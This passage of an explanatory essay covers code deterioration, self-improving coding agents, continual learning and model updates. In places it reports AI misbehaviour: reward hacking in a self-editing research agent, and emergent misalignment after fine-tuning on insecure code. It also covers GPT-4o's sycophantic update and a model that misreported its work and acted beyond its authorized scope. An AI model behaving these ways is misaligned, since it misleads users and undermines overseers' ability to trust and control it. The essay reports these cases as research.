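where C is its cyclomatic complexity and L is its number of lines. A function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a weight of 200. Ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each have a weight of 20, or 200 together. A program made up of these 11 functions has an erosion of 50%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. This is what Lehman's second law predicts when nobody works to keep a program simple.

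Human programmers' code was better by both measures, with average verbosity of 19% and average erosion of 34% across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 44% and 68% for the agents. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues add that agents' code deteriorates several times faster per step, but that comparison is less informative because a step in the benchmark adds a substantial feature, while a human commit may change a few lines. When agents solved *SWE-CI* tasks, which involve editing existing projects, they changed fewer lines than the developers had, but their code scored worse on an index of maintainability.

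It is unclear how much the deterioration hurt the agents. No model completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier steps, on only 14.8% of steps. When Orlanski and colleagues told it to avoid bloated code, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but its success rate fell to 9.2%. With most models and prompts, code quality started higher but declined about as fast as before. So cleaner code did not help agents pass more tests, at least within eight steps, which fits SWE-Maintain's finding that working code mattered more than tidy code.

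Snorkel AI, the benchmark's sponsor, has since tested newer models. By November 2026, the leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page showed GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, only three more steps than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 13.3%. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was 16%, below the average for the human projects, but its erosion was 56%, well above theirs.

Much stronger models improved surprisingly little. Agents may still overlook many small details, or some hidden tests may check details that the instructions don't specify. A single failed test fails the step and usually the later steps too. On the core tests alone, which cover behavior that the instructions state or show, GPT-6 Astra passed 69% of steps.

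### A company that doubled its output

Evidence from a real company looks much better for AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

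AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes in their coworkers' output in the same month. By this method, AI raised output about 1.5 times. The pull requests also became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are only weakly reassuring. The number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times, though more slowly than total output. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

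The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

### Why the benchmarks and the company differ

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, mainly because the company had people to repair the damage. If an agent breaks something in a benchmark, it stays broken unless the agent happens to fix it. At a company, a test, a colleague or a customer may catch the failure, and somebody corrects it before the next change. Pan and colleagues did not study code that people and agents maintain together, which is the usual situation. But their results suggest such repairs are valuable, since agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' once the earlier tests passed.

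The measures also differ, because a hidden test counts every failure it detects, while developers undo a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is better than fixing it. A two-cent billing error would fail a test but might never lead anyone to undo the change. Developers can also keep difficult tasks for themselves, whereas in a benchmark the agent gets every task. The steady share of reversals is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence against small regressions or slow decay.

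The age of the code also seems to matter. In repositories the company had created since 2022, AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older ones the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Even so, owners of legacy code may see smaller gains.

Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests for all earlier tasks after every change. This takes few resources and would probably prevent much of the damage they measured. But many owners of legacy code would first have to write such tests.

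## AI agents that edit their own program

A coding agent can also maintain its own code. In practice, it edits only its scaffold and leaves its weights unchanged, as in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). For example, an agent might give itself a better tool for editing files or a rule to attempt each task three times and submit the best result.

### Why trial replaced proof

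The strictest test of whether such a change is an improvement predates language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. The program searches for a replacement and this proof together, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings, and how to measure its success, or utility. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the program rejects a slightly better replacement if waiting for a much better one has higher expected utility.

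The machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and others have proofs that would take too long to find.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a new testing tool may help one AI agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that predict what the model will do with it, and nobody has them. Even if AI made proofs easy to produce, they could establish only narrower facts, such as that an editing tool never changes the wrong lines, and not that an agent with the tool will solve more tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the agent and test the result.

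### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
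4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the others.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, while another solves 30% and has none. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent. This gives the system a chance to find improvements that build on an agent with a mediocre score.

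Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits were fairly ordinary. They let agents view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

The agents may have become good at these particular tasks rather than at programming, because the system chose agents by their scores on the same tasks, and the model that proposed improvements had access to the hidden tests for the failed task. But the best agent from the SWE-bench run also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, so most of the improvement was probably real. The improvement did not always carry over to other models. The best agent from the Polyglot run, which used OpenAI's o3-mini for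 the exercises, was only about one percentage point better than the original when two Claude models replaced o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Children that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
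| No archive, edits only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the original agent made every edit, compared with 30 when agents edited themselves. About a third of the gain therefore seems to have come from agents getting better at editing agents. Without the archive, the score barely rose, because one bad edit made every later one harder.

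About 39 of the full DGM's 80 edits produced an agent that could no longer edit code. Among the others, two edits in the best agent's line of descent lowered its score before later edits raised it again.

In the decision rule for changing code, p, the chance of a failure, was about 49%, which would be far too high for a benefit system. But L, the cost of a failure, was small. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so one that failed after the first 10 wasted about $60, plus the cost of writing the edit. The whole SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

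### The Self-Improving Coding Agent and its successors

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) always had the best agent so far edit its own code next. They ranked agents by test scores, cost and speed, with half the weight on test scores and a quarter each on cost and speed. Under their formula, cutting the cost of a task from $2 to $1 counts as much as raising the score by five percentage points.

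The agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The score fell from one version to the next eight times, though with so few tasks many of the falls could be chance. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing under a five-minute time limit, so the agent might have improved less if it had always had plenty of time. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as storing open files, it often kept proposing variations of it.

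The same method barely helped on mathematics and science questions. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude additions meant to prompt reasoning interrupted a model that had already learned to reason in training.

Later systems have scored much higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents compared their failures on several tasks, or compared their work with another agent's attempt at the same task, before editing themselves. With 24 edits in about 40 hours, an agent using a small open model improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks.

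An earlier method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 77.9% with the same number of edits. It chooses parents by how well all their descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run value of each line of descendants would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine. In practice, they have to estimate that value from tests.

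The strongest evidence of useful self-editing in 2026 probably comes from AIDE², a Weco AI system. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that it tried 99 rewrites of a research agent in eight days and accepted seven. It accepted a rewrite only if the agent's average grade rose on data the agent could not see. This precaution mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran had improved the scores the agent could see.

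The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Some accepted rewrites may have scored higher by chance, since they raised the grade by an average of only about 0.011 each and the researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. But the final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

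Edits tuned to a score can damage qualities the score does not measure. In this case, one such quality improved, as the agent's rate of reward hacking (getting a high score without achieving the intended result) fell from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks.

It is less clear whether AIDE² gets better at improving itself. In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues then let an improved agent do this job in three runs of 50 steps and compared it with the human-built agent in three others. The average final grade was 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The researchers rightly call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

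### Do these scaffolds become legacy code?

None of these runs was long enough to test whether self-edited scaffolds become steadily more complex, as Lehman's law predicts. The final AIDE² agent came from only seven accepted rewrites, and the DGM tried 80 edits in two weeks. By comparison, Israeli and Feitelson studied 14 years of Linux development.

AIDE² still shows early signs of the problems common in legacy code. It added a rule to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it had never changed a choice. They also call the agent complex and hard to interpret, and they don't know which parts improve its performance or whether some are unused leftovers. In the broader sense of the term, the agent arguably became legacy code within eight days, without anyone retiring, because no person had designed its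 parts.

The selection method helps such leftovers survive. AIDE² accepts a rewrite only if it raises the grade, and deleting a useless rule usually leaves the grade unchanged. Selection does favor removing waste that costs money, because each agent had a fixed budget per task and shorter prompts left more money for trying solutions. On two of the benchmarks, the final agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter than the original's. Owners of ordinary programs similarly have little reason to remove waste unless it is expensive.

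Scaffolds that people edit can accumulate clutter too. *Cortex* (2026) presents a tool for measuring whether each instruction to an agent helps, and observes that instruction files "grow the way documentation grows".

Changes to a scaffold can also cause regressions. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tested agents as their scaffolds changed. The worst loss of earlier abilities was about 5% when the tools changed, but 35% when the set of agents they could delegate work to changed. People supplied these changes, so the figures do not measure self-editing, but an agent that reorganizes its own helpers could plausibly have the same problem.

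The main difference from legacy code is that nobody depends on these experimental agents. Their developers can discard a bad version and return to an old one at almost no expense. That would change if a company built a product around a self-edited agent, because its customers would rely on the agent's behavior. Srikanth and colleagues mention compatibility with existing product features as an obstacle to using their agent. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating each scaffold edit like a change to safety-critical software, with regression tests, a gradual release and a way to undo it. These precautions would make self-editing safer, but slower and more expensive than in the experiments.

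### AI that writes its developers' code

Companies that train AI models also use them to write tools and training code, though people still direct the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

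Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The models' ability has really improved, but Anthropic warns that the figures depend on how inefficient the original program was. Real training code is usually much better optimized, so the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on training Gemini is probably a better guide to what one such improvement would save there.

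Claude now does software clean-up work that people had long put off. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This is a single estimate, but it suggests that some flaws had survived mainly because fixing them took too much labor, and that AI can remove that obstacle.

Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code. But Claude writes it faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude also review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

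Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to build its own successors without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). As of May, Claude could often carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person, but it was still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

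## Changing a model's weights

Changing the AI model inside an agent means changing its weights, which in some ways resemble undocumented code. Training set the weights, so no programmer had a reason for any particular one, and nobody could follow Chesterton's rule by finding out why it is there. In many networks, every weight is also used for every answer, so a change that helps with one task can affect all the others.

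In other ways, weights are easier to change than code. Small changes to weights usually have small effects. Raising one weight from 0.530 to 0.531 hardly affects a network's answers, whereas reversing one comparison in a billing program may make every bill wrong. Training can also repair many parts at once, and nobody has to find the faulty ones first. It uses a method called gradient descent. The training program gives the network examples, measures the error in its answers, and calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. It then moves every weight a little in the right direction and repeats the process, often millions of times.

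### Do neural networks rot?

Hanson expects minds to rot as software does, but a commenter under his post argued that neural networks are an exception. A programmer turning one working program into a very different one usually has to go through versions that don't run. A network still works at every step between the old task and the new one, so training can change it gradually and reuse what it has learned. The commenter added that human brains improve for decades while taking on one task after another, and blamed their later decline on aging cells.

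Hanson replied that people are the best learners we know of, yet the systems they build still become fragile, and that neural networks had not yet dealt with systems that complex. He also doubted that aging cells explain all the decline in human minds. He expected networks to have the same trouble as programmers if they ever designed their own architectures.

Part of this reply is out of date, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, which is complex. But that shows what a network can do after one long period of training, not how well it adapts if developers keep retraining it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers almost always freeze a network's weights before people use it. When developers have a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new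 data together, even though this can cost millions of dollars. Hanson would expect people to start again like this when a system has become hard to adapt. Two well-documented problems, forgetting and loss of plasticity, help explain why developers do so.

### How networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting is a regression in which a network's performance on old tasks drops sharply as it learns new ones. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) explains that this happens because training on the new task overwrites what the network learned for the old one.

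A network with only two weights is enough to show how. Let g be a pair of numbers that give how fast the error on the new task rises as each weight rises, and let h be the same pair for the old task. A training step on the new task changes the weights by −ηg, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the error on the old task changes by about

−η(g₁h₁ + g₂h₂)

Suppose g is (3, 1), h is (−2, 2) and η is 0.01. The error on the new task falls by 0.10, but the error on the old task rises by 0.04, because lowering the first weight helps with the new task and hurts the old one. The training program doesn't detect this, since it measures only the error on the new task.

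One remedy, called replay, is to mix stored examples of the old task into the training. The step then follows g + h = (1, 3), and the error falls by 0.06 on the new task and 0.04 on the old. Another remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the old network and penalize the new one for giving different answers, which resembles running the old and new versions of a program side by side. Like that comparison, both remedies protect only the behavior that the chosen examples exercise.

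### How networks lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after long training on earlier ones. Dohare and colleagues tested for it with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then repeated this with thousands of other pairs. Later pairs were no harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. This is about the accuracy of a linear network, which lacks the intermediate layers that make deep networks powerful.

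In a second test, the researchers trained a network to distinguish five kinds of picture, then added five more at a time until it had 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier learning helped at first but became a handicap after 40 kinds, and by the end the continually trained network's accuracy was 5% lower.

The third test had a simulated ant-like robot learn to walk by trial and error. When the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps, a standard training method did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and by 20 million it failed every time. This matters for agents that learn from their own actions, because their training data change with their behavior even when their surroundings stay the same.

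Several things go wrong inside such networks. Many units, the simple neuron-like elements that make up a network, go dormant and contribute almost nothing, rather like dead code. Others become near-duplicates. The weights also tend to grow, which makes a training step of the same size matter less. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use an "effective learning rate" to describe this. For plain gradient descent, in networks whose answers don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, it is

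η / ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. Lyle and colleagues found that raising it again helped networks replace features they had learned from early data. But the increase has to be temporary, since a network also needs small steps to make fine adjustments.

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, scores each unit by how active it is and how strong its outgoing connections are, and occasionally replaces the lowest-scoring unit with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's existing answers. In the test with 100 kinds of picture, the method replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the handicap disappeared. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well in the ImageNet test. Dohare and colleagues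 conclude that neural networks don't inherently lose plasticity, and they have good evidence for networks of this size.

### Gradual change and larger models

Sudden changes of task make the problem worse. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (February 2026), Liu and Mou trained a small network to memorize random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, then replaced the labels with new random ones. After 50 abrupt changes, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing. When they instead blended the old labels into the new ones in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed near 100%, with only a slight loss after the 35th task. Changing the labels in two steps helped less. Gradual change also helped a small language model that had to learn one cipher after another.

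Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a good solution as the task changes, if each change is small enough. This is close to a formal version of the commenter's argument against Hanson. But Hanson would dispute, among other things, the proof's assumption that each task is a slight distortion of the last, so that an equally good solution always exists nearby.

Nearly all of this work used small networks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026) trained eight language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents words. Each model read 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, then started again with English, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers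 trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell.

Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. Larger models also benefited more from the other languages before they declined. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

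T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks, and P is the number of weights. Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures are consistent with an earlier study, in which models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while those with 7 billion showed no consistent decline by that point.

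Relying on the formula for the largest models would be unwise, because they are hundreds of times bigger than any in the experiment. The effect was also small, and differences in how well other languages prepare a model for Vietnamese often hid it.

Three of the models also trained on an even mixture of all eight languages, with no changes of task, and they lost plasticity too. The one with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than at the first test, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time. This fits Liu and Mou's finding that abrupt changes speed up the loss, but such changes can't be the only cause. Dormant units don't fully explain the loss either. In one model, over 95% of the units in one layer went dormant, but the model with the most severe loss had no such rise in dormant units after its fifth cycle.

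The commenter's claim that networks don't rot is therefore too strong, at least for standard training methods. But Hanson's explanation doesn't fit the evidence well either. He blames rot on content that people have fitted to an architecture, but researchers could restore a network's ability to learn by replacing a few little-used units without changing its architecture. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy for large language models but did not test it, so it is uncertain whether it would work as well there.

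### Side effects of narrow changes

Developers often want to change only one thing about a model. In 2022, Meng and colleagues showed how to edit a single fact by calculating a small adjustment to the weights in one layer. After they edited the location of the Eiffel Tower, the model placed it in Rome, even when they reworded the question.

Changing one fact, however, should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit gives a man a new son, the man's other children should gain a brother. Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of such cases in 2023 and found that models often failed to make the further changes. Edits can also damage unrelated knowledge. In 2024 Gupta and colleagues made many successive edits to the same model, which lost earlier edits and other abilities gradually at first, and then suddenly. A single edit sometimes ruined a model, but the same group later traced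 those cases to a bug in the editing code.

A full update can cause regressions even if it makes the model better on average. Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 850. The new model might get 90 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 40 wrong that the old one got right. Researchers call these 40 cases negative flips. Average accuracy rises by five percentage points, but 5% of the answers that users could rely on are now wrong. A company has to compare the two models question by question to see this. Echterhoff and colleagues reported in 2024 that their training method removed up to 40% of the negative flips when they updated from one version of Meta's Llama model to the next.

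Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can have surprising side effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as teaching material. So the models seem to have learned something about the intentions behind the code, not just how to write it.

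*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that was in the model before fine-tuning. In tests, a fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut this to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have activated an existing pattern, much as Knight Capital's reused flag activated the old Power Peg code.

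Emergent misalignment is an exception to the principle that small changes to weights have small effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it occurs in models of different families and sizes, even when developers restrict fine-tuning to one very simple adjustment to the weights. The cause is still in dispute. One explanation is that a broadly misaligned model is more stable and fits the training examples better than one that misbehaves only when it writes code. But researchers have tested the rival explanations on different data and models, so the explanations are hard to compare.

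The damage can also be hard to repair. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. After 10,000 of these, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when its instructions resembled those in the original coding data, it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. A developer who ran only the standard test would have thought the repair had worked.

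### Removing weights

Pruning, which removes weights or whole units from a trained network, is the closest counterpart to deleting dead code. Developers can usually remove a far larger share of a network than of a codebase. In 2015 Han and colleagues cut a well-known image network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. They alternated between deleting weights and retraining, so that the remaining weights could make up for the missing ones. In 2023 Frantar and Alistarh removed up to 60% of the weights from language models that had about 175 billion weights each, without retraining and with little effect on how well the models predicted text.

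Unlike dead code, though, most of these weights took part in the calculations, but they made little difference on average. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruned image networks kept nearly all of their overall accuracy but did much worse on certain pictures, often unusual ones. Similarly, an owner who watches a program for three months may delete a year-end routine because it didn't run in that time.

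Pruning can also save little time. Deleting individual weights leaves scattered gaps, and ordinary processors often run the model almost as slowly as before. Removing whole units saves more time but usually does more damage. A heavily pruned model might also be harder to retrain, because larger language models kept their plasticity longer, but this is only a guess.

### Two updates that OpenAI withdrew

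In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

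OpenAI's tests mostly looked good, but none of them measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence, because such trials also count thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the release on April 25. By April 27 the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) compared the company's account of this "AI personality bug" to a good report on a software outage.

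In September 2026 OpenAI caught a regression in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had said that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra apparently lost at least some of that improvement.

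The main difference between the two cases is that by 2026 OpenAI had tests for the behavior that got worse and was willing to cancel a release because of their results. After the GPT-4o update, it had promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. It also turns old failures into regression tests, as programmers do. For example, it says it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that testers had found in earlier rounds.

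Both cases also show an advantage of weights over old code. OpenAI describes its updates as further training of a pre-trained base model, so the next update doesn't have to build on a bad one. The company can also keep the old weights and return to them within a day. But it can't easily keep only the good parts of an update, because the effects are spread across the same weights, whereas a programmer can often undo one faulty commit and leave the others in place. OpenAI lost the update's other improvements when it restored the old GPT-4o to remove the flattery, and it gave up a more capable model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over two kinds of bad behavior.

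## Would advanced agents leave themselves unoptimized?

People decide when to change or withdraw today's models. An advanced agent that controlled its own scaffold and weights would have to make those decisions about itself, and the record of ordinary software suggests that it might leave much of itself alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Complex systems that have adapted a great deal are costly and risky to redesign.
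2. Advanced agents will be complex systems that have adapted a great deal.
3. An agent will leave a part of itself alone if improving it would cost or risk more than it would save.
4. Competition eliminates an agent only if its waste is large enough for a rival to beat it.
5. Therefore, even under competition, much in advanced agents will survive without earning its keep, possibly including their values.

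In premise 3, the agent applies the decision rule for clean-up to itself. An agent's values are the outcomes it ultimately tries to bring about. Acting on them can mean giving up something a ruthless rival would keep, as when an agent refuses to cheat its customers or spends part of its income on art. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, examines whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge asks how human values might survive among many competing AIs. If the argument is right, they might survive as slack, meaning resources or features that competition has not forced an agent to give up.

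### Hanson's aging minds

Hanson (2016) works out a version of this argument in detail in *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of brain emulations, or ems. These are computer models that closely copy the signals in particular human brains. An em has the same mental habits as the person it came from, and it is easy to copy. Competition pushes nearly all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Yet nobody can usefully reorganize ems beyond a limited set of tweaks, because brains are complex and poorly understood. For example, ems don't need sex to reproduce, but Hanson expects demand for sex and romance to persist.

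Ems also rot, becoming less flexible as they adapt to particular work, and within a few centuries of their own experience they can no longer compete with younger ems. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that fresh scans of young humans would replace them. He also criticizes visions of a superintelligence that improves itself forever while preserving its values, because he thinks they don't sufficiently account for rot. Lemire (2015) disputes the idea, which he restates as a law covering "any software system, including advanced intelligences".

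Hanson explained the mechanism in *Rot*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. When a program has to meet a new demand, programmers usually make matching changes in several parts. After that, anyone who changes one of those parts has to change the others. Refactoring helps, but less each time. Callard asked why programmers don't avoid changes that tie parts together this way. Hanson had no good answer, except that anyone who writes a lot of software sees it happen. He added that a more general design can prevent the problem, but that such designs are hard to find and people typically don't bother to look.

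This is a weak point in the case for premise 1. If programs rot partly because people stop looking for better designs, an agent with plentiful labor could look for much longer. Hanson also accepts that generalist species are one clear exception to rot, since they have kept their ability to adapt for eons. He suspects that maintaining this ability continually uses a lot of resources, which an advanced agent might also be able to spare.

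### The case for thorough self-improvement

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2008 talk on "The Basic AI Drives", published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would try to improve itself, because a more efficient algorithm would help it pursue its goal for as long as it exists. An agent that examines itself can also look for flaws that no rival has found yet, whereas markets and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that competitors are exploiting now. So even if premise 4 is true, the agent may remove waste that competition would have left in place.

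Omohundro qualified this claim: he expected an agent to remove its flaws only if doing so was "not too expensive", which leaves room for premise 3. He also called self-modification a "very sensitive" action, since a change that subtly altered the agent's goals could make it act against its present goals forever. He therefore expected agents to study themselves closely before changing anything and to protect their goals, so their values would survive even if they were easy to change.

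Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. An agent whose goals took up a lot of storage might delete the parts it never expected to use, though he thought this unlikely. An agent might also give itself a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and let others know about it to deter attacks. The second case is a problem for anyone who hopes that values will survive competition, because competition gives the agent a reason to change its values.

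In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k more. If k is 0.5, each gain leads to another half as large, and the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If k is above 1, the gains keep growing. In these terms, rot would make k fall as an agent changed itself. Yudkowsky thinks k could be well above 1, partly because he sees no sign in the fossil record that each advance in human intelligence took evolution much longer than the one before. He expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck or to improve very fast, with only a narrow range in between.

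Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that brains are hard to redesign. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the brain to tangled old financial software that comes without its source code, and Yudkowsky calls brains "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code". But Yudkowsky expects deliberately designed minds to be easier to improve, so the two disagree about whether advanced agents will be the kind of system that premise 1 describes. Developments since 2013 somewhat favor Hanson, because an agent's weights come from training rather than deliberate design. However, further training can improve those weights without anyone understanding them.

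### Why connected parts are hard to change

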